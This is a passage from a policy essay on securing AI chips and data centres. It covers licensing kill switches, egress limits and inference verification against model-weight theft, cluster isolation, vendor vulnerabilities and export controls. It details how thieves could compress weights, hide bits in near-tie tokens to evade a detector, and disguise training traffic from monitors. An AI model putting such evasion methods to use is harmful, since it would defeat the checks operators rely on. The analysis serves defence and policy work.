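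Supporters of FlexHEG agree that secret access is unacceptable. Petrie and Aarne want its design and code to be open source so that anyone can search them for backdoors, and they suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Owners would know the rules before buying. This openness would address the objection to secrecy, and the checks would give China better evidence that the chips have no backdoors than a denial from Nvidia. But the parking-brake objection would remain, because an owner who knows all about a licence requirement still cannot remove it.

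Nvidia accepts some means of stopping AI. In September 2026, it presented Sentry, a hardware system that can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds if the agent crosses a security boundary, according to *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026). This is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 statement as long as the customer controls Sentry.

American lawmakers have also proposed shutting down models instead of chips. A July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or stop models that cost at least $100 million to train (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). A developer could obey by stopping its own software, without any change to the chips.

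### Stolen keys, mistaken shutdowns and pressure from states

NVIDIA warns that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This is only partly true of offline licensing. A thief who stole the issuer's key could create licences and run smuggled chips, but could not use the key to stop other people's chips. To do that, a hacker would have to block licence renewals or destroy the key and all its backups.

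The issuer can make its private key harder to steal by requiring signatures from several independent organisations, and can limit the damage from a theft by using different keys for different batches of chips. But Petrie's security blocks have the issuer's public key built into their circuits, so if someone stole the matching private key, the issuer could not switch chips already sold to a new key. His firmware version lets the issuer replace the key, but anyone who could sign Nvidia's firmware could also remove the licensing system.

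NVIDIA's argument about mistaken shutdowns is stronger. An official might enter the wrong serial numbers or wrongly suspect an honest company. NVIDIA points out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. Most licensing proposals cover only the accelerators in AI data centres, but hospitals and other essential services increasingly depend on those too. Every honest owner would bear this risk for as long as the system operated, while the benefit would come only when the issuer had good reason to cut someone off.

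Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would reduce the harm with a "bill of rights", a set of uses that a chip always allows even without a licence, which might include small clusters and approved programs. But owners could refuse to update these permanent permissions, so a loophole in them might be impossible to close. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing a chip gradually, because a full shutdown would also disrupt other work on the same system. This gives honest owners time to appeal, although dishonest owners can keep working too.

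The hardest problem is state coercion. If BIS issued the licences, the US government could threaten to stop the computers of a foreign company or a whole country during a trade dispute. Supporters of export controls see that power as part of the appeal, but foreign buyers would see it as a reason to choose another supplier. Ansari considers the buyers' political objections harder to overcome than the technical problems.

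Several states could share control of the licences. The number of signatures required would then decide who could put pressure on whom. With five states, the choices include:

| Signatures needed for a licence | States that must refuse to stop a chip | States that must agree to keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | Five | One |
| Any three of five | Three | Three |
| All five | One | Five |

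If one signature is enough to keep chips running, no state can cut off another's chips on its own, but any member can keep a smuggler's chips running. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop everyone's chips by refusing. A majority rule avoids both problems, but three allies could still act together against the other two. A country that expected to be outvoted would have little reason to buy the chips.

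Nvidia has refused to build a kill switch, but its customers could still be coerced. The US government could try to order Nvidia to put a limit into a future firmware release, and Nvidia already has the keys to sign it. Customers could refuse the update, but they would then miss security fixes. Because most of the firmware is closed source, customers who installed the update might not know about the limit until it took effect.

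## Using network equipment to isolate and limit AI clusters

An accelerator is of little use for training a leading model unless it can exchange data quickly with thousands of others. Companies that make network equipment can therefore help limit large training runs without changing how accelerators calculate. They can also help slow model theft, because a hacker who copies the weights has to send them out of the data centre.

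An operator can severely restrict a data centre's connection to the outside world without slowing a training run that stays on one site, because training depends on the fast internal links. NVLink, the fastest, connects chips within a rack. InfiniBand and Ethernet connect chips between racks, commonly at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second or more for each chip. The whole data centre shares its outside connection, which the operator controls with its own routers and firewalls. A service that answers questions in text sends only a few kilobytes per page over that connection.

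### Slowing the theft of a model

An egress limit caps the speed of outgoing network traffic. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

| Speed of the outside link | 8 bits per parameter (1 terabyte) | 1 bit per parameter (125 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
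| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days |

The last column matters because thieves can compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100, cutting the time needed to steal it from months to days. Thieves can compress a model more than a company would because they don't need the compressed version to run quickly and can repair the damage with further training.

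The lower figure has better support. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, compressed to about 1 bit per parameter and then repaired, scored 54.9 per cent on a standard knowledge test, against 56.5 per cent for the original. The comparison starts from 16-bit weights, so a model that already uses 8 bits would shrink only about eightfold. The figure of 100 is based on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, not on a full test of its answers. An operator should still assume that compression could cut nine days to little more than one.

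Slowing a theft helps only if someone is trying to detect it. Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 1 per cent, a 200-day theft succeeds 13 per cent of the time, while a 10-day theft succeeds 90 per cent.

Ordinary routers and firewalls can already cap traffic, so vendors have little to build for a basic limit. But a hacker with an administrator's password could raise the cap, so a stronger limit needs hardware that nobody can adjust remotely, as in RAND's proposals for protecting weights. The operator has to find every route out of the servers that hold the weights and arrange another path for large backups and datasets. It also has to leave enough capacity for customers, which is harder if they receive images or video. Brown and colleagues suggest producing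 images and speech on separate servers, so that the language model's servers send out only text.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary" egress limits around the systems that hold its weights. It expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to get a model out undetected. Anthropic also had to learn how data left its internal systems for this work, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It said security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed the limits among its main controls, but it did not claim to stop state hackers who use previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also counts egress controls among its basic defences. Neither company states the data rate its limits allow, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

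### Leaks hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls the server running a model can hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers by changing some of the words. An egress limit cannot completely block this, because the service has to send answers to its customers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model's answers on a second, trusted server. A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, the trusted server should choose nearly the same tokens, so data hidden in an answer would show up as disagreements. The trusted server can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing it.

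On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the amount of data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of what would fit without it. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days with the check, instead of about one.

Honest servers sometimes disagree too, because of rounding. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one disagreement in 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers, depending on the model. Its detector therefore adds up evidence over many answers and gives more weight to disagreements that rounding is unlikely to explain. The detector caught a simulated thief who did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could limit changes to tokens where the model's choice was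 nearly a tie. On one model, the detector did not catch this thief within 250 answers at any leak rate tested, up to 0.03 bits per token.

At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 270 trillion tokens, so the check can make stealing a whole model very slow. It cannot prevent short secrets from leaking, because a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype to check whether answers from its production systems come from a specific set of weights. The company also signs all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one harmless fault. Such checks need a complete record of the answers, made by equipment that a hacked server cannot control.

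### Programmable network cards and switches

A server's operating system normally controls its network card, so a hacker who takes over the operating system can often change the firewall rules too. A programmable card, such as Nvidia's BlueField or AMD's Pensando, has its own processor, memory and operating system. The operator can keep the firewall rules on the card and manage the card over a separate network, so that the server cannot alter the rules. The card can then refuse connections to unapproved machines, cap outgoing traffic and keep records for the security team. A switch can apply similar rules to a whole rack.

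The vendor has to build a network card that stays secure even if the server is compromised, and the operator has to decide which machines may communicate. OpenAI tightened such rules in August 2026 after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early tests of OpenAI's model Astra. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI redrew its network boundaries so that taking over a single job would not by itself give access to the internet or to internal networks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also lists isolated test environments and stronger encryption of model weights. Programmable network cards are one way to enforce such boundaries.

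The main drawback of isolation is inconvenience, because researchers constantly install software and move data. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. Inference is easier to isolate than research because it exchanges little besides prompts and answers.

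If a program encrypts its data before they reach the network card, the card can still record which machines communicate, when and how much. That is enough to detect a text server uploading a terabyte, but not to distinguish stolen weights from a legitimate backup of the same size. If the card encrypts the data instead, it can inspect them first, but whoever controls the card can then read them too, which confidential computing is meant to prevent.

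Network equipment also shows only part of a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues note that cards and switches get information only about the devices directly connected to them. Management software can map the whole cluster, but an operator could tamper with it. NVLink traffic within a rack does not pass through the network cards.

### Letting chips connect only to approved partners

In 2024, RAND researchers proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips that can communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with any others. A company could use such a group, or pod, to run models and train small ones, but would struggle to combine many pods for a large training run. O'Gara and colleagues suggest enforcing this by having each chip encrypt everything it sends, with only approved partners receiving the keys. They also describe a version in which a regulator can change how many other chips each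 chip may connect to.

The vendor would have to build these checks into the chip or its firmware. Nvidia's newer chips already encrypt NVLink traffic for confidential computing, so they have some of the necessary circuits. Chips fail regularly in large clusters, so the operator would need permission to replace them, and a dishonest operator could use the replacement process to add extra ones. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a few hacked chips could act as a bridge between pods and pass on the combined results of all the others. An attacker would then have to break into far fewer chips than under a licensing scheme that controls each chip separately.

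Ansari rates such limits as speculative if built into chips but near-term if applied by outside equipment. BIS once asked for comments on limiting communication outside a pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second per chip. Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would prevent leading training runs without harming legitimate scientific computing.

Scher and Thiergart propose limiting AI clusters with network equipment alone, which would also work with chips already in use. They base their example on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, trained in pods of 128 H100s. Each pod trains a copy of the model on different data. After every step, the pods exchange gradients, which show how each parameter should change. At 16 bits per parameter, each pod sends and receives about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. A pod that only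 answers questions in text needs about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second between pods. Loading the model into a pod at that speed would take 75 days, so the vendor would have to build equipment with a physical switch between a slow and a fast setting. The operator could use the fast setting briefly, for example once every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch without seeing any code or weights. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden radio transmitters, and Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage to block them. The limit may be too low for services that produce images or video. A country that left the agreement could also return the equipment to the fast setting immediately.

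### Recording traffic to check a training run

Under an agreement to limit training, inspectors could also leave the links fast and record the traffic. The recording would strengthen checks that rerun parts of a declared job, which inspectors could pick at random, and would make it harder for the developer to invent a false history afterwards.

By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a single Llama pod sends about 11 petabytes of gradients a day, so a whole cluster would send too much to store. The recorder could keep only hashes while the developer keeps the data. Inspectors could then request a sample and use its hash to check that the developer had handed over the original. They would still have to allow for rounding when comparing the sample with the rerun. If the chips had encrypted the traffic, the developer would also have to provide the keys.

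For this to work, a vendor would have to build a recorder that misses nothing and signs its records. On optical cables, a simple splitter can copy the light to the recorder without noticeably slowing the traffic. The operator would have to let inspectors examine every link, since it could hide a job by leaving a single cable unrecorded. The United States and China would probably each distrust a recorder built by the other, so they would need a design that both could inspect. Reruns also require a trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart urge starting on early because such infrastructure takes years to develop.

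A cheaper recorder could log only the volume and timing of traffic. Pods often exchange gradients in regular bursts, which can reveal that training is under way. A developer could disguise these bursts with meaningless traffic, though this would take up capacity on the links.

### How training over slower links weakens these measures

Developers can reduce the traffic between pods by letting each pod train alone for many steps before exchanging results. In tests that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model with 150 million parameters trained about as well as usual with 500 steps between exchanges. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than usual with 125 steps and even worse with 500. Other researchers compressed gradients by a factor of 117 without harming fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.

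Scher and Thiergart assume that combining the two methods could reduce traffic by a factor of 10,000, so that a Llama pod would need only about 13 megabytes per second. This estimate is rough because the results come from different tasks and mostly from small models. At that rate, a limit of 1 gigabyte per second would be about 75 times higher than the pod needs and would not restrict it. The proposed limit of 1 megabit per second would still slow its training by a factor of about 100.

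A developer might try to exchange gradients whenever the switch was on its fast setting. Sending 810 gigabytes at 400 gigabits per second takes only 16 seconds. But in the 48 hours between fast periods, a pod would complete about 28,000 training steps, far more than the few hundred in the tests.

Ansari reports that, since those tests, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Developers can also use isolated pods to generate training data, which requires little communication. Much of the computing power used in reinforcement learning already goes toward generating such data, because a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones.

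Training across several sites also conflicts with egress limits, because gradients must leave each site. A link that carries 13 megabytes per second could also carry out a one-terabyte model in about 21 hours. The operator can reserve the link for its own sites and use network cards to block other destinations, but a hacker who controlled the receiving site could still collect the weights there. Training across sites is also harder to monitor. Ansari notes that programs that recognise training from power and network data become less accurate when a job is spread over several cloud companies. Inspectors would need records from every site, possibly in several countries, to reconstruct a single training run.

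## Security flaws in the vendors' own products

Attestation, location checks and network limits all depend on vendors' software and firmware, which have flaws. Most AI companies use the same few products, so one flaw can expose much of the industry, but the vendor can also fix it just as widely with a single update.

One example is a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which connects containers to a server's GPUs. A container is a package that holds a program and the files it needs, and cloud companies use containers to run several customers' programs on one server. In 2025, the security company Wiz found that a customer could build a container that took full control of the server. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, that customer could then steal or alter the data and models of everyone else on the same hardware. The flaw scored 9.0 on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10, and affected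 AI services at all the major cloud companies.

Developers who rent whole servers faced less danger because they don't share them with strangers, though one of their engineers could still have downloaded a malicious container. Three days after Nvidia announced the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known attacks in the public catalogue of flaws run by MITRE, a US non-profit. An entry made that early doesn't rule out later attacks.

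Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same tool a year earlier. Wiz advises cloud companies to separate customers with a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, in addition to containers. Only the cloud company can add that barrier, although Nvidia can repair its toolkit.

### From discovery to the refusal of old versions

Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Nvidia published its security bulletin 59 days later, and Wiz described the flaw publicly two days after that. Researchers usually stay silent until a fix is ready so that they do not help attackers, but someone else could find the same flaw in the meantime.

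Many customers get Nvidia's fixes through other companies, which adds further delay. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-security response centre, lists the notices that followed an Nvidia bulletin of 24 July 2025. Dell published its notice the next day, Lenovo on 13 August and the Linux company SUSE on 3 September. Also on 3 September, Dassault Systèmes approved a newer driver for workstations certified to run its design software (*July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities*, 2025). A customer that installs only drivers its software supplier has approved would have waited 41 days after Nvidia's bulletin.

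Some operators do not know whether they need a fix. In a forum post titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company running Dell servers for a financial customer asked Nvidia whether it had to patch machines with no outside connection. The company had no Nvidia support contract, and Dell had told it to ask Nvidia. Isolation reduces the risk from this flaw because an attacker needs access to the machine first, but a dishonest employee or an infected file could still provide that access.

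Updates take longer still to reach large training clusters. Operators of a service that answers questions can update a few servers at a time while the others handle users. A training run uses all its servers at once, so engineers usually save the run, stop it, update every machine and restart. If an accelerator costs $2 an hour, stopping 20,000 of them for two hours costs $80,000, but a new driver that slows a 60-day run on them by 3 per cent costs about $1.7 million. Operators therefore have good reason to test an update for weeks, or to wait until the run ends.

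Responsibility for installing fixes is often divided as well. A customer who rents whole servers typically installs the driver, while the cloud company maintains the equipment that manages the servers, so each relies on the other to patch the rest.

The last step is to stop trusting old versions. An operator can configure its scheduling software not to send jobs to servers that lack the fix. A developer that uses confidential computing can refuse to send its model's key to a GPU with outdated firmware. Nvidia can make old firmware fail attestation everywhere by withdrawing its reference values, but doing this too soon would cut off honest customers who were still testing the update.

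### Drivers, memory and server controllers

Almost every program that uses an Nvidia GPU relies on Nvidia's driver. On 30 September 2026, Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws, 98 of them in the driver and 16 in vGPU, its software for dividing one GPU among several virtual machines. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that some of the driver flaws could let an attacker run code, gain privileges or read data. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026), the worst of the 114 was in the Linux version of the vGPU manager and had a severity score of 9.9. Cloud companies that share GPUs among customers had the most reason to update quickly.

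Flaws in memory chips are harder to repair. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that rapidly reads certain rows of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip their bits. Researchers had known about this "Rowhammer" effect in ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on an Nvidia GPU, the A6000, and used it to make AI models less accurate. Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which repairs any single flipped bit in a small block of memory.

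Error correction worked as a defence for about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four Nvidia workstation cards and caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 work. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fell in the same block, which is more than error correction can repair. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack crashed the GPU about once an hour. A cloud company may need 20 minutes to recover from each crash, so an attacker could keep the card out of use for up to a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the computer.

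The attacker must already be able to run programs on the GPU. The four cards use GDDR6 memory, while leading AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory. The results therefore do not show that an H100 is vulnerable. The attack matters more for smaller cloud services that rent out workstation cards. Nvidia can make the attack harder through software, but it can't replace the memory in cards it has already sold.

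Flaws in server controllers give an attacker the widest control. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer inside a server that lets administrators restart, monitor and reinstall the machine remotely, even when its main processor is off. Whoever controls the BMC can tamper with the server from beneath its operating system. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in BMC software from AMI, which many competing server makers use. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login and received the maximum severity score of 10.0. By June, CISA had listed it as one that attackers were known to be using.

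A vendor's fix for a flaw can also fail. Nvidia's security researchers found that an attacker could install altered firmware on some of Supermicro's BMCs. Supermicro released a fix in January 2025, but the security company Binarly found a way around it, and Supermicro released another that September.

Operators of large clusters also use software that manages thousands of servers together. In September 2026, Nvidia disclosed 14 flaws in one such product, Infrastructure Controller. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) describes the worst, which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, as login credentials written into the program. Far fewer companies use this product than use Nvidia's driver, but an attacker who took it over could reach all of an operator's servers.

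| Layer | Worst severity | Reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container Toolkit (2025) | 9.0 | AI services at all major cloud companies | Bulletin 59 days after Wiz's report |
| Driver and vGPU (2026) | 9.9 | Most users of Nvidia GPUs, for at least some of the flaws | Updates released with the bulletin |
| GPU memory (2026) | Not scored | Four tested workstation cards | Nvidia planned a notice 118 days after the report, but cannot change the memory in cards already sold |
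| AMI's BMC software (2025) | 10.0 | Servers from several makers | AMI fixed its code, then each server maker had to issue its own update |
| Infrastructure Controller (2026) | 9.8 | All versions up to 1.9 | Fixed in version 2.0 |

### What a stolen signing key can do

A vendor delivers all these repairs as signed updates, so someone who stole the signing key could deliver malicious code the same way. In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and stole internal files, including two certificates and keys for signing Windows software. Other criminals soon used the leaked certificates to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's.

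Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft had made an exception for old certificates to keep old hardware working. Blocking the certificates outright risked disabling legitimate Nvidia drivers too. A vendor that loses a widely used signing key therefore has to either leave customers exposed or risk disabling drivers they need.

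The stolen keys could not sign GPU firmware. The theft of a firmware key would be worse, because the thief could sign firmware that every chip trusting that key would accept. Nvidia could switch to a new key only on chips it had designed to accept more than one key.

### What vendors could be asked to do

Many of the driver flaws from September 2026 were memory errors, such as reading past the end of a block of memory or using a block after releasing it. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Nvidia already writes some of its firmware in SPARK, a language that lets engineers prove that certain errors cannot occur. Rewriting a whole driver would take years, so it makes sense to start with the code that handles data from untrusted users. A safer language would not have prevented the Container Toolkit flaw, which came from a configuration mistake, or the credentials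 left in Infrastructure Controller. It also would not have prevented the flaw that Security NEXT's *AI向けストレージ基盤「NVIDIA AIStore」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) describes in Nvidia's AIStore storage software, which gave outsiders access to management functions without a login.

If vendors published a list of the parts in each product, operators could more easily find out which of the products they use contain a flawed component. The Container Toolkit flaw also affected Nvidia's GPU Operator, a separate product that installs the toolkit automatically, so a company could have been exposed without choosing to install the toolkit. Component lists take little effort to produce, but they help only operators that keep an accurate inventory of their machines.

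Open firmware would let outsiders look for flaws without Nvidia's permission. Without it, Gu and colleagues had to use patents and intercepted messages to infer what the H100's security processors do. Publishing the code would also help attackers, so a vendor should have it reviewed and its flaws fixed first. If a vendor will not publish its firmware, outside auditors could examine it confidentially. Nvidia's *Security and Compliance* lists certifications such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, but these assess how a company manages security and do not involve a line-by-line review of its drivers or firmware.

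Vendors can protect signing keys by keeping them in tamper-resistant hardware and requiring several employees to approve each signature. They could also publish the hash of every firmware release they sign. A customer that found firmware with a valid signature but no published hash would then know that someone had misused the key.

Support periods matter because chips stay in use long after the leading laboratories replace them. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans security updates through 2028 for its Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. Volta includes the V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, so some owners will have had 11 years of fixes. This is generous, and Nvidia could make the support more useful by announcing its end date when it sells each chip.

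Finally, vendors could warn AI laboratories before they warn the public. Lin and colleagues told not only Nvidia about their attack but also Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, which gave those companies time to prepare. A laboratory with valuable model weights in its own data centre has just as strong a case for early notice. But every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so vendors would have to keep the list short and require secrecy. Smaller operators need clear public advice instead. For example, OSG (2026), a consortium of research computing sites, told its members which of Nvidia's newly announced flaws were most relevant to them.

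The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these requests legal duties. Makers of digital products sold in the EU must keep a component list, normally provide security updates for at least five years, and notify authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act does not require them to publish the component list or open their firmware.

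### One common stack or several

Using several vendors' chips limits the damage from any one flaw. Suppose each software stack has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw that attackers know about. If every data centre uses the same stack, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them are exposed. With three equally common stacks whose flaws are independent, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one stack is exposed rises to 27 per cent.

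Using chips from several vendors helps most against outages. An AI company that runs its service on both Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs can keep operating if a flaw forces it to shut down one of them. Using several vendors does much less to prevent theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. A developer that puts the same model on three kinds of chip gives thieves three systems to attack, and the model is only as safe as the weakest of them.

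Different vendors' stacks also share some components and weaknesses. Competing server makers use AMI's BMC software, most clusters run Linux, and the TEE.fail attack worked against both Intel's and AMD's processors. Each extra stack also needs engineers who understand it, test its updates and follow its security notices. A company like Google can afford this, but a university with two security staff is probably safer maintaining one stack well.

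Nvidia's popularity also attracts researchers, such as those at Wiz, who find flaws that Nvidia then fixes for everyone. A less common product may have fewer published flaws only because fewer people have looked for them. The argument for vendor diversity is strongest across the industry as a whole, with different companies choosing different vendors and each properly securing what it chose.

### How AI that finds flaws changes the balance

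AI has made finding flaws much faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit them. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the number of flaws disclosed each month across all software rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

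Nvidia's bulletins fit this pattern. Its May 2026 driver bulletin covered 14 flaws, the worst of which had a severity score of 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The September bulletin covered eight times as many. AI is a likely reason for the increase, but Nvidia may also have carried out a large internal review or saved up fixes for one release.

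In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw the software's maker didn't yet know about. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said there were "probably many more out there", according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026).

Attackers may gain even more from using AI to study fixes. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the vendor repaired, then attack customers who have not yet updated. Google's researchers think this is a more likely explanation for the rise in attacks than a surge in newly discovered flaws. In February, BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw that an AI agent had found in its remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days, and five more had started by the end of the week.

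*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a seemingly different finding, that attackers exploit flaws an average of seven days before a fix exists. Both findings can be true, because a few flaws that attackers exploit secretly for months can pull the average to before the fix, even if most attacks come after it.

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to make software harder to attack than ever once developers use it routinely, but warns of a dangerous transition first. DeSouza runs Google's security business, which sells protection against such attacks. Still, the argument is sound for a company like Nvidia, which has the source code and can search all of it before each release. One such search protects every customer, which is a real advantage of a common stack.

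Customers benefit only after they install the fixes, and AI has not shortened that step nearly as much. If attackers need four days to exploit a newly announced flaw, a customer that waits 41 days for its Linux supplier's fix is exposed for more than five weeks. AI laboratories could shorten this exposure by reserving some servers for testing updates and by agreeing in advance which flaws are serious enough to interrupt a training run. Nvidia could help by releasing urgent security fixes separately from new features, so customers have less to test.

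## Who can make vendors act, and whether they should

Nvidia repairs its software because the customers who pay for its chips want it to. Few of them would pay Nvidia to turn away other buyers, inspect their buildings or report them to the government, so a vendor will do these things only if it chooses to or someone forces it to.

### What a vendor gains and loses

If Nvidia sells a GPU for $30,000 at a 75% gross margin, as Epoch AI assumes, it makes a gross profit of $22,500 whether the buyer is a hospital or a smuggler. If a foreign army then uses the chip, people outside the company bear nearly all the harm. Economists call such harm an externality, and it is the usual reason for regulating an industry that would prefer to regulate itself.

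For now, the chip shortage makes vendors less tempted to sell to questionable customers. While buyers are queuing, Nvidia can refuse one and sell the same chips to the next, so it loses little by refusing. Once supply catches up, each refusal will be a lost sale, and governments should expect vendors to be less willing to check customers.

A vendor also loses business if customers stop trusting its chips, but customers disagree about what makes a chip trustworthy. AI laboratories want protection against theft, and Nvidia built confidential computing without being legally required to. Foreign cloud companies don't want their supplier reporting on them to Washington. If left alone, vendors will therefore tend to provide the security their customers ask for and neglect measures that guard against the customers themselves.

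The threat of punishment gives vendors a reason to obey US export rules. For each violation, BIS can impose a civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater. Individuals who break the rules wilfully face up to 20 years in prison. Actual fines are usually far below the maximum. In 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, or 27 per cent of the sales, for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei without a licence. At that rate, a vendor with Nvidia's margins would make money on an illegal sale even if BIS caught it every time. This calculation leaves out criminal charges and the loss of future licences, which probably worry executives more than fines do.

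Political pressure has recently made Nvidia act faster than the threat of fines has. After Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang became public in November 2026, lawmakers and advocates predicted that Congress would tighten chip exports (The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, 2026). By the middle of the month Huang was no longer chief executive, and the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access as the first policy response to the scandal (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). Nvidia announced its new compliance programmes two weeks later, when Huang had been reinstated and was about to appear before Congress (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026). An investor has since sued the board for rehiring him.

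Nvidia began requiring location checks within a month of the scandal, even though it had been able to do so for most of the previous year. This kind of pressure depends on an embarrassing story about one company and fades when the story does. AMD, which had no such scandal, felt much less pressure.

### What an export licence can demand

BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, so it can require a vendor to act before a sale without any new law. The most ambitious attempt was the AI diffusion rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. Under the rule, eighteen close allies could buy freely, countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and every other country faced a cap on its total chip imports until the end of 2027. The cap was about 50,000 H100s, or 790 million in total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses for remote access.

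A cloud company could avoid the caps by becoming a "validated end user". To qualify, it had to meet US standards for physical security and cybersecurity, and a company with sites worldwide had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries. The rule offered companies access to chips in exchange for better security, and few other measures have done this on that scale.

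The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It has since negotiated with countries one at a time. In November 2025, for example, it allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Separate deals can be tailored to each buyer, but other buyers cannot tell in advance what requirements they will have to meet.

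Policy on China has changed even more often. In April 2025, the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, and in July it said it would allow them again. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent.

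In January 2026, BIS said it would judge applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, after previously refusing nearly all such applications. An independent laboratory has to review the chips before export, Nvidia has to show that American buyers have enough, and the Chinese military may not use them. Newsday reported that China may also import no more than half as many H200s as Nvidia sells to US customers. The limit depends only on US sales of the same chip, so American purchases of newer chips don't raise it. Nvidia welcomed the terms as "a thoughtful balance".

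The administration collects the 25 per cent payment as an import tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States for review. It uses a tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for a licence application.

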